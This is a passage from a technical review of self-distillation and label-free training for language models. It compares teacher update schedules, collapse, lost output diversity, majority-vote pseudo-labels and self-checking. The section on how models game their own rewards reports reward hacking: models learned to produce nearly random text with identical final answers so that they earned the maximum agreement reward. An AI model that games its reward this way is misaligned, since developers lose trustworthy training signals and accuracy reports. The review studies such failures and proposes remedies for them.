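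However, the cosines describe only a first small step and predict the final score poorly. With a thinking teacher, Qwen3-8B gained at least 13 points in the thinking-off test even though the cosine similarity was negative. The researchers also used GRPO gradients to estimate ∇J, which may favour GRPO in the comparison.

Other experiments support the finding about reference solutions, with some exceptions. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a non-thinking teacher. The model's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with correct solutions and to 67.6% with solutions to other problems. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that a polished solution gave Qwen3-1.7B 1.3 points more than no solution, but the difference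 was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete solution trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but the model finished below its starting score.

All of this applies to problems the model may already be able to solve. It can't hold for new facts, because a teacher without the articles on the 2025 disasters can't teach the facts in them.

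### Measurements that separate the cases

To find out what a flat loss means, developers need measurements that bring in the truth or change the context.

Developers should measure claim accuracy on held-out questions that cover reworded facts from the training documents, facts the model knew before training, and facts it got wrong before training. As in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on the newly taught facts measures learning, and accuracy on the known facts measures forgetting. The questions the model got wrong would show whether the student has kept an error it shares with its teacher. Developers should count true, false and declined answers separately for each group.

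*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes a good control for physics problems. One teacher sees a version of the problem that supplies the formula, another sees exactly what the student sees, and a third sees the formula for a different mechanism. If the three teachers' students improve equally, the formula did not cause the improvement. A similar control for biographies gives the teacher shuffled documents, which can't teach the student the right birth years. If the student still stops saying "I don't know", it must have picked up that habit from the form of the teacher's answers.

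**Loss on factual tokens alone.** Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that in a set of legal questions, citations made up 81% of the loss weight and the answers only 5%. If the average loss were 0.05 on the citations, 0.2 on the remaining 14% of tokens and 2.0 on the answers, the overall loss would be 0.17, which looks low even though the model has hardly learned the answers. When Heimann and Jacob gave each group of tokens equal weight in training, a Qwen model scored 0.76 at distinguishing right from wrong answers on the taught facts, compared with 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning (0.5 is chance).

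In self-distillation, the loss measures only agreement with the teacher, even on factual tokens, so it is better to record the probability the student gives to the true token. This requires text in which the facts are known. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses synthetic biographies, built so that a model can predict certain tokens only if it has learned the fact.

Developers can test whether the student has learned to guess about people absent from the training documents by asking it about invented people and counting how often it declines to answer. If it declined 70 of 100 such questions before training and declines 10 afterwards, it now guesses on 60 more. The training loss doesn't show this change because the invented people never appear in the training data.

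## Why does learning level off or go into reverse?

In many self-distillation runs, the student's score rises within a few dozen steps, levels off and then falls. With a frozen teacher, the score levels off because the student eventually learns what the teacher's extra context adds. A teacher that is updated along with the student can keep the score rising for longer, but it can also pick up the student's errors and reinforce them.

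### The ceiling set by a frozen teacher

Suppose the student gives an answer a probability of 0.10, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a hint in the teacher's prompt triples those odds. The teacher then gives that answer a probability of 0.25. Training raises the student's probability until it also reaches 0.25 and the correction falls to zero. If different hints lead the teacher to different answers, the student settles on an average of them, as in the birth-year example. After that, the score can improve only if the student memorises individual answers, or if something it learns on one problem happens to help on another.

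A plateau doesn't prove that the student has reached this ceiling. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs in which learning stalled early, while the teacher and student still differed considerably. When the teacher was a version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, the loss kept falling and the student improved substantially.

### Counting the same hint twice

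Now suppose developers copy the student's weights into the teacher once the student reaches 0.25. The hint triples the odds again, so the new target is 0.50. Two more copies raise it to 0.75 and then 0.90. The hint contains no new information, but the loop counts it again after every copy. This raises the score past the old ceiling if the answer is true, but if it is false, both models drift towards the same error. The divergence between them then shrinks to almost nothing as the probability they give the false answer approaches 1.

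When the teacher is updated along with the student, changes build up with some kinds of context but not all. Once the student has learned a date from a document, showing the same document to the updated teacher changes little, but a writing habit can build up more easily. Kim and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with one that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step. With the moving teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses shortened more sharply and its accuracy fell further. They describe a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence carries over to the teacher.

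### Comparing ways to update the teacher

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, varied the speed of a moving-average teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights θ_T move towards the student's weights θ_S:

θ_T ← (1 − α) θ_T + α θ_S

Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 was trained on mathematics for 50 steps with SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, and tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It scored 32.7% before this training. When α, the share of the student's weights mixed into the teacher at each step, is 5%, the starting weights make up only 8% of the teacher after 50 steps.

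| α | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 57.9% |
| 1% | 56.0% |
| 2% | 52.7% |
| 5% | 34.4% |

The fastest-moving teacher wiped out nearly all the gain. In a further test, the teacher moved only once every ten steps and stayed frozen in between. Moving it 40% of the way to the student each time, about the same speed as 5% per step, gave 55.0%. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 57.5%, slightly better than the frozen teacher. The constant small changes therefore seem to have done more harm than the total distance the teacher moved.

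The size of these gains is hard to interpret. This model scored 72.0% on similar competitions when Kaur and colleagues tested it, so 32.7% is a low starting point. If the limit of 14,336 tokens cut many responses short, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

Fifty steps is also too short to reveal some failures. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions for up to 300 steps. The teacher's prompt usually contained one of the student's own successful responses to the same question. The 100-step scores in the table come from separate runs.

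| Teacher | After 100 steps | Best in 300 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 69.7% | – | 72.5% |
| Moving average, 4% per step | 71.3% | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 75.5% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Copied every 50 steps until step 100, then frozen | – | – | 76.5% |
| Copied only when the student passes a check | – | 80.9% | 80.6% |

Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps looked best after 100 steps, but in the longer run accuracy dropped from 74.4% to zero between steps 187 and 189 and never recovered. The model had begun to repeat itself. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the copy at step 150, when the student's output was unusually erratic. The teacher took on that state all at once, and later copies made recovery impossible. The run that stopped copying at step 100 did not collapse, which supports this explanation.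 Across three random seeds, copying every 50 steps always led to collapse on chemistry and biology, but not on physics or tool use.

The last row of the table is their own method, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh or CGTR. It copies the student into the teacher only if three conditions hold:

- enough steps have passed since the last copy;
- the student's average reward has risen by a set margin since then;
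- the longest recent responses are not too long compared with the average.

In the chemistry run, the student was copied into the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The student never received enough reward for a fourth copy, so the teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218.

CGTR's reward comes from an answer key, so developers without an external reward can't use it. They could still freeze the teacher between copies and monitor response length, but they couldn't check whether the student had improved before copying it into the teacher. Keeping the teacher frozen throughout training is safer in that case, but it lowers the limit on how much the student can improve.

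### Collapse over a series of tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The table gives its average score on ten benchmarks after each stage.

| Stage | GRPO | Self-distillation, frozen teacher | Self-distillation, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
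| Tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | 0.1% |
| Programming | 69.9% | 52.6% | 0.0% |

With the frozen teacher, self-distillation kept up with GRPO for two stages and then fell behind. Its AIME score fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% after the last. With the faster teacher, the model collapsed during the third stage and endlessly repeated the LaTeX command that puts a box around a final answer.

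This collapse is a clear example of an error shared by the student and teacher. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for a boxed answer, but the tool-use prompts did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student kept writing the command for boxing an answer, the teacher gave it high probability because its weights followed the student's, and the next update made the command even more likely. The divergence between the two models fell sharply as the output became useless. Leaving a random three-quarters of the tokens out of the loss reduced the damage, but the average after the third stage was still only 23.5%.

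In the comparison with GRPO, self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high, and the larger steps could account for some of the forgetting. Robert and Qader also point out that Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite when training on a single task, where SDPO damaged earlier abilities less than GRPO did. They suggest that self-distillation generally forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning and more than reinforcement learning. Another result from Wang and colleagues fits that order. After three tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 71.8% with GRPO, 11.6% with self-distillation and 0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

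### Early peaks and leaked context

Accuracy can also fall during a training run on a single task. In April 2026, Yang, Qin and colleagues introduced a method called RLSD to prevent this. When they used self-distillation alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell. Over 100 steps, more and more responses referred to a solution the model had not seen. One response included the remark "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation".

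They explain the reversal by splitting each update into two parts. One part moves the student towards the average of the teacher's targets. The other depends on which solution is in the teacher's prompt and averages to zero over all possible solutions.

In the birth-year example, the first part is zero once the student gives each year a probability of 0.5. But a document that gives 1931 still pushes "1931" up by 0.5, and one that gives 1934 pushes it down by 0.5. These pushes cancel on average, but each one changes the weights. Yang, Qin and colleagues argue that the changes accumulate and tie each question to its own hidden solution. For a birth year, this is memorisation, and the developer may want it. In mathematics, it can train the student to rely on a solution it won't have when it is used.

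The argument that the pushes accumulate is not a proof, since they could cancel. But it predicts that leakage will persist however little of the teacher's output is used in training, as long as the hidden solution influences the direction of the update. The researchers tested this by training on only the teacher's most likely token, and then on only the student's most likely token. Leakage increased during training in both versions, and was worst with the teacher's top token and mildest with the student's.

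### How RLSD divides the work

RLSD uses a verified reward to decide whether to encourage or discourage a response, and the teacher only adjusts how much each token counts. As in GRPO, each response gets a score A, which is positive if its reward beats the group's average and negative if it falls short. Each token then gets the weight

A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip( (q/p)^s, 0.8, 1.2 ) ]

where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token, s is +1 if A is positive and −1 if it is negative, and "clip" limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The setting λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps.

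In the earlier example, the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02 and the student gives it 0.20, while for "Therefore" the teacher gives 0.40 and the student 0.10. Ordinary self-distillation always discourages "Wait". In RLSD, the reward determines whether a word is encouraged or discouraged, and the teacher can't reverse that. At the start of RLSD, if the response is correct and A is 1, training encourages both words, with a weight of 0.9 for "Wait" and 1.1 for "Therefore". If the response is wrong and A is −1, training discourages both, with a weight of −1.1 for "Wait" and −0.9 for "Therefore".

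Yang, Qin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.5% |
| Self-distillation with full solutions | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO and self-distillation losses added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

Simply adding the two losses did worse than GRPO alone, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues also found. RLSD kept improving over 200 steps and beat GRPO even when GRPO trained for 400 steps.

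These results cover one model, with no repeated runs reported. The formula lets the teacher change a token's weight by at most 10% at the start and not at all after step 50, so only the reward guides the last 150 steps. That small early adjustment would have to explain the whole advantage over GRPO, which is surprising enough to need replication.

A reward doesn't guarantee stability either. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) applies self-distillation to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Some runs collapsed after their peak, which the paper compares to the collapses common in reinforcement learning with verified rewards.

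### Why frequent answers gain and rare ones fade

An average score can also rise while the model loses some of the correct solutions it used to find. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers whose prompt contains a correct response, often one the student wrote itself. They derive the distribution that such training aims for:

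π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( E[ i(y; d) ] / (1 + β) )

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability for response y, d is the demonstration in the teacher's prompt, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The term i(y; d) is the logarithm of the factor by which including d in the prompt multiplies the probability of y, and E averages this term over demonstrations. In the matching formula for reinforcement learning, the reward replaces this average. Two correct responses with equal rewards therefore keep the original ratio between their probabilities under reinforcement learning, whereas under self-distillation the one that resembles more of the demonstrations becomes more probable relative to the other.

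For example, suppose the student solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1, and fails otherwise. Three-quarters of its correct responses use A, so three-quarters of the demonstrations do too. Suppose also that each demonstration multiplies the probability of its own method, relative to the other, by four, and that β is zero. Training multiplies A by 4^0.75 and B by 4^0.25, so the ratio of A to B rises from 3 to 6. If the updated student supplies the next teacher and the next demonstrations, the ratio rises to 16 and then to 55, and method B almost disappears even though it never produced a wrong answer.

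The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of science questions, averaging three runs of each.

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
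| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, the difference in pass@1 is within the variation between runs, but the difference of about five points in pass@16 is not. The scores of 71.9% and 83.6% belong to the model trained with GRPO, although Robert and Qader's review presents them as the scores before self-distillation. The table therefore shows that self-distillation left the model with less variety than GRPO did, but not how much variety either method removed.

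In a more controlled test, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a network with several valid routes, some short and some long. The self-distilled model did well on networks like those in training but solved almost none where the researchers had blocked some of the routes, because it had learned only the easy routes. Using more varied demonstrations from other models did not help. The teacher follows whichever demonstration is in its prompt, but the student has to average over all of them and still favours the same routes as before.

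Nicolicioiu and colleagues also warn against using the entropy of the next-token probabilities to monitor diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but solved fewer problems in 16 attempts. A model can vary its wording while using the same method every time.

A model's average score can fall without a loss of diversity. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, the teacher's prompt contained a solution to a different problem. When training continued from 100 to 400 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 55.4% to 51.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 75.8% to 79.2%. The model also became less consistent, as the most common of its 12 answers was correct for 64.2% of problems, down from 70.0%.

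A preference among correct answers may also contribute to forgetting. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given success rate, the smallest possible change to a model keeps its correct responses in their original proportions. If training raises the success rate in the two-method example from 40% to 80% and A and B stay at 3 to 1, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.33. If the ratio shifts to 16 to 1, the divergence is 0.44, although the model solves no more problems. Earlier work links a larger divergence to more forgetting, but the proof only assumes this link.

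### Model collapse over generations

Researchers had described a similar loss of variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. According to Robert and Qader, Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that rare outputs disappear first and the model then converges on a narrow range of common ones. Shumailov's group called this model collapse and traced it to the limited number of samples in each generation.

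If an answer has a probability of 1% and the next model trains on 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. In that case, a model trained only on those samples can't learn the answer, and neither can its successors. An answer with a probability of 50% practically never vanishes in this way.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add generated data to it. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples, and sampling noise adds one unit of squared error. If each new batch replaces the old one, the expected error is 10 units after ten generations and keeps growing. If developers keep all the data, the nth batch is 1/n of the total, so it adds 1/n² units. The expected error is then 1.55 units after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65.

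Only part of this mechanism applies to a single fine-tuning run. The student starts from existing weights, so it doesn't lose an answer just because the samples don't include it. In on-policy training, the targets also include probabilities for tokens the student didn't sample. If the teacher is frozen, the student's new errors never enter the teacher's weights, so they aren't passed on through successive generations of teachers.

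A run becomes more like such a chain when the teacher is updated to follow the student, or when the model writes a new training set in every round, as in the experiments of Li, Zhao and colleagues. The model may then lose rare but correct answers through limited sampling as well as through the preference for common demonstrations.

Robert and Qader note that a reference solution brings real data into every step, but only through the teacher's prompt. They conclude that model collapse describes the pattern of lost diversity in on-policy self-distillation but not its cause. The bound of Gerstgrasser and colleagues does not directly apply, because it depends on real data staying in the training set. If the teacher's context is the model's own writing, the loop contains no real data beyond the prompts. The closest equivalent to their remedy would be to mix human-written text into the student's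 training data.

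## Can the model's own agreement or self-checking replace a reward?

Several remedies for early peaks and collapse, such as CGTR and RLSD, depend on an answer key. Developers without one can sample several answers from the model and treat the most common as correct, or ask the model to check its own work. Both approaches have raised mathematics scores over short training runs. But neither can detect an error that the model makes consistently, and a model that trains for long enough on rewards it generates itself tends to learn to get them without solving the problems.

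### When a vote finds the truth

A majority vote works if correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong attempts reach different ones. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Three attempts reach the right answer, 12, and the other five, each with a different mistake, reach five different numbers. Most attempts are wrong, but 12 is still the most common answer, so it becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct.

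A vote among the model's own answers fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 when asked for the capital of Australia will typically answer Sydney in five or six of eight attempts, so the pseudo-label will usually be wrong.

Taking more samples makes a majority vote more accurate only if the model already favors the true answer. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the model gives the true one a probability of 0.6, the vote is right 73% of the time with nine samples and 85% with 25. If that probability is 0.4, accuracy falls from 27% to 15%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates noise in the vote from the error that arises when the model's most likely answer is false. A larger sample reduces the noise, but the other error can persist however much training data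 developers add.

### Putting the winning answer in the teacher's prompt

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-OPSD, which adapts the method of Zhao and colleagues to problems that come without solutions.

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, each up to 4,096 tokens long.
2. A script extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Responses without a readable answer don't vote.
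3. If fewer than half of the eight responses give the winning answer, the procedure skips the problem. It also skips the problem if all the readable answers agree, because there is nothing to correct.
4. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the longest agreeing response in place of a reference solution.
5. The student trains on the responses that disagreed. At each token, forward KL moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

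For example, suppose five responses answer 12, two answer 7 and one runs out of tokens. 12 wins with five of eight votes, so the student trains on the two responses that answered 7. If 7 were the true answer, this training would move the student away from its only correct responses.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. TTRL is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a response for matching the majority answer.

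| Qwen3 model | No training | TTRL | GRPO with answer key | Self-distillation with gold solutions | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, thinking off | 41.0% | 41.8% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 49.5% |
| 8B, thinking off | 43.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| 4B, thinking on | 74.9% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| 8B, thinking on | 76.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

With thinking off, U-OPSD scored 8.5 points higher than the untrained model at 4 billion parameters and 10.7 points higher at 8 billion. With thinking on, it gained about 2 points. U-OPSD also beat self-distillation with gold solutions when thinking was off, by 3.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.3 at 8 billion. With thinking on, it led by 0.9 points at 4 billion and had no lead at 8 billion.

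These results don't show that the model's own solutions are better than gold ones, because U-OPSD also trains on a different selection of responses and lets them be four times as long as in the original method. Shrestha and Tessier found that Qwen3-8B gained even more from solutions to unrelated problems than from correct ones. A control in which the teacher reads a response to another problem would show how much of U-OPSD's gain depends on the vote.

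### How sensitive the method is

Li, Wang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 64 training problems against the dataset's answers. About 60 problems passed the agreement threshold, and about eight of their labels (13.3%) were wrong.

The loosest agreement threshold did best, even though a stricter one should remove some of these errors. Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 58.6% when three-tenths of the responses had to agree, 57.1% when half did and 44.4% when nine-tenths did. With eight responses, the nine-tenths threshold requires all eight to agree, which leaves no disagreeing responses to train on, so the score is close to the untrained model's 43.6%. A strict threshold can therefore fail by leaving too little training data, even if its labels are more accurate.

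The teacher's prompt also had to include the reasoning. When it contained only the winning answer, accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points and ended below that of the untrained model. The direction of the KL divergence mattered even more. With reverse KL, responses averaged 2,700 characters at step 25 and 99,000 from step 125 onwards, as the model repeated phrases or brackets until it reached the token limit. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 99% to 33%.

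All these experiments used Qwen3 models and competition mathematics. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 25 steps and reported the best of six, which favours trained models over untrained ones. If six equally good checkpoints each had independent measurement noise of one point, the best would score about 1.3 points too high on average. This bias matters most for the two-point gains with thinking on. The researchers had not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. The default settings averaged 57.1% in the threshold tests but 54.3% in the main comparison, a difference larger than the 2.3-point lead over gold solutions.

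*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) introduces a similar method. The samples converged on a wrong answer in 41 of 1,493 cases. In preliminary tests, a second round of training sometimes helped, but further rounds lowered performance.

### Wrong votes and minority answers

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined how wrong votes affect the model as training continues. Its method, CoDA, samples ten responses to each problem and keeps the problem if at least two give the same answer. The teacher is given one response with the most common answer, and the student trains on a new response of its own.

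With this part of the method alone, accuracy on the HMMT competition rose early and then dropped sharply. When the researchers used the answer key to remove problems where the majority answer was wrong, accuracy stayed much steadier, which is good evidence that wrong votes contribute to the late decline. But the filter barely changed final average scores. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% without it and 53.9% with it.

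CoDA tries to limit the damage without an answer key by adding a loss on responses that lost the vote. For each token, this loss is

log( 1 + (p / p₀)^0.1 ) − log 2

where p is the student's probability for the token and p₀ is the original model's. Guo, Yue and colleagues describe it as a way to stop minority answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start. But the formula keeps pushing after that point. Its slope with respect to log p is 0.050 when p equals p₀ and still 0.038 when p has fallen to 1/150 of p₀. If the majority says "Sydney", this loss discourages "Canberra". The researchers acknowledge that a minority response may be correct, so they give the term a small weight and apply it to at most one response per problem.

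The full method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on five competitions from 52.0% to 54.6%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 29.7% to 36.1%. Self-distillation with gold solutions reached 54.8% and 35.8%, respectively. Accuracy also declined more gradually with the full method than with the vote alone. The paper gives two scores for the smaller model without the added loss, so the loss contributed either 0.8 or 1.8 points.

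### Asking the model to check its own work

A vote needs answers that a script can compare, but a model can be its own judge on any kind of text. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used this approach in off-policy training. The model writes eight solutions to each question and then puts each one through three checks:

- It reads the solution, infers what the question must have been and compares that with the real question.
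- It looks for errors of fact or logic.
- It judges whether the solution is correct.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if all fifteen verdicts are positive.

| Qwen3-4B, average of two tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.3% | 57.7% |
| Science | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Programming | 41.3% | 45.5% |

The abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics, but this is the sum of the gains on two tests, which average 8.4 points. A single prompt that asked whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points. Lee and Liang chose checkpoints using separate validation questions, which is fairer than reporting the best test score, although those questions have answer keys.

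In programming, Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered solutions lowered the model's score, whereas Zhang and colleagues at Apple had found large gains without checking any code. Sampling may explain the difference, because Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8, half the temperature in the Apple team's main test.

Fifteen positive verdicts are strong evidence that a solution is correct only if the model's mistakes as a judge are independent of one another. If the model approved a false solution at random half the time, the solution would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing all fifteen checks. If the misconception that produced the solution also led the model to approve it 99% of the time, the chance would be 86%. Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes, train the model to satisfy its own checker or make it more confident in flawed reasoning.

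In *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, Pan and colleagues weight responses instead of discarding them. The model writes one attempt per question, and the teacher reads the finished attempt with a warning that it may be misleading. A frozen copy of the original model rates the attempt from 1 to 5. The attempt's weight in the loss is

w = 0.5 · s · c + 0.5 · u

where s is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, c is the judge's confidence in the rating and u is the student's average uncertainty about the tokens. An attempt with the top rating, a confidence of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a weight of 0.45. An attempt with the lowest rating and the same uncertainty still has a weight of 0.05, so the procedure never excludes it completely.

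Average accuracy on eleven benchmarks rose by 8.9 points for Qwen3-4B, to 70.5%, and by 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B, to 76.7%. The self-ratings probably explain little of this. At the three training steps reported, the model gave at least 99.2% of completed attempts a 4 or a 5, so weighting by the rating alone treated nearly all attempts alike. Qwen3-4B still reached 68.4% with that weighting, a gain of about 7 points out of the full 8.9. It reached 69.9% with weighting by uncertainty alone, which involves no judgement of quality.

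Accuracy peaked at step 150 and then fell, although the judge grew more confident and the student less uncertain. The share of highly rated attempts that got a confident rating of 5 rose from 26.5% at step 50 to 42.8% at step 300. Pan and colleagues warn that the judge can confidently endorse wrong answers and share the student's biases. They also tested the method only on benchmarks with checkable answers, so they haven't shown that it works on the open-ended tasks that motivated it.

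Chen and Li (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*, looked for a better signal inside the network. They counted how many neurons contributed to the tokens of a response, and found that the model was more often wrong on questions that activated more neurons. But training on the 20% of questions with the lowest counts did not consistently beat training on the 20% with the highest. They suggest that a model learns the least from the questions it answers most reliably.

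### How models game their own rewards

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each response whose answer matched the majority answer among 32 responses. When the model trained on about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

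*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. All its responses agreed on 0, so each received full reward.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five self-made rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly every setting tested eventually lowered accuracy, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding a response for its total probability led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

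For a majority-vote reward, they show that an ideal update changes the probability P of the majority answer to

P′ = P · e^(1/β) / ( P · e^(1/β) + 1 − P )

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, three such updates raise an answer from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true, just as in sharpening. In practice each update covers only part of this distance, but if the majority answer never changes, its probability tends to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

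The same researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. The correctness of its greedy answer changed on only three of them. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's original preference. Even so, after training on any one of six problems it had mostly answered wrong, the model could solve two problems it had not trained on. Training directly on these two had also changed its answers from wrong to right, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

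Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Developers can stop training when accuracy falls on a small labelled set, and 1% of the training problems was enough. They can compute the majority answers once from the original model and keep them fixed, so that later errors don't change the labels. They can also train only on the one-third of problems where the model's answers agree most. The last two methods need no answer key, but neither would correct a wrong answer that the model gives confidently.

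U-OPSD may be less vulnerable to this kind of gaming, because agreement determines the teacher's input and does not earn a reward. Once all the responses to a problem agree, the procedure skips it, so training does not push the model further towards that answer. But if that answer is wrong, nothing would correct it. Runs of 150 steps are also too short to rule out a later decline. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

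### Leaving false answers out of the loss

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, applied self-checking to facts. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model to question its first answer before it replies. A training example about the capital of Australia might read as follows.

1. The model answers "Sydney".
2. A larger model writes a related question, such as which city houses Australia's parliament.
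3. The model answers that question without seeing its first answer, and says "Canberra".
4. The model answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in its prompt, and now says "Canberra".
5. A judge model notes that the first and second answers conflict, so the example ends with the model declining to answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning on this example would also make "Sydney" more probable. VeriFY therefore leaves every false answer out of the loss but keeps it in the text that the model reads. The model learns to react to the mistake without learning to produce it. A stricter version leaves everything up to the last false answer out of the loss.

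The table shows the shares of correct and false answers on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, for three of the eight models tested. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

| Model | No training, correct / false | Trained on everything | False answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 70.5% / 6.6% | 74.3% / 9.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1% / 42.8% | 44.1% / 6.7% | 52.5% / 14.1% |
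| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5% / 21.4% | 60.5% / 14.9% | 62.3% / 12.4% |

Both versions greatly reduced false answers, but the results give only mixed support for the idea that training on false answers reinforces them. Leaving them out increased the share of correct answers in all eight models, but it lowered the share of false answers in only three and raised it in five. The main benefit was that models declined fewer questions they could answer.

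VeriFY also needs a lot of outside information. It uses reference answers to determine which first and second answers are false, and two larger models to judge the answers to the related questions. A developer without these sources could leave out answers that fail a vote, but "Sydney" would pass that vote.

### What a vote would need in long text

Li, Wang and colleagues say that open-ended text would need a softer test of agreement than an exact match. One option is to compare whole responses. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov suggest choosing the medoid, the response most similar on average to the others. He and colleagues describe a method that groups responses by meaning and rewards those in large groups. But two biographies that differ only in a birth year are almost identical by most measures of similarity, so either method could select the false one.

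The alternative is to vote on individual claims. A program must first split each text into claims and match those that state the same fact, such as "born in 1874" and "aged 30 in 1904". Suppose a model writes eight biographies of a chemist. Four say she was born in 1874, two say 1876 and two give no year. Developers would have to decide whether a biography that gives no year counts against 1874, which has half the votes if it does and two-thirds if it doesn't. Counting omissions as disagreement would remove many true but obscure details, and the student might learn to write vaguer text.

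The procedure must then give the winning claims to the teacher. There may be no single biography that contains all of them, so a program would have to list them or write a new biography, which could introduce further errors. The student's loss also needs a target at each token, so the procedure would have to find the words in each response that state a losing claim.

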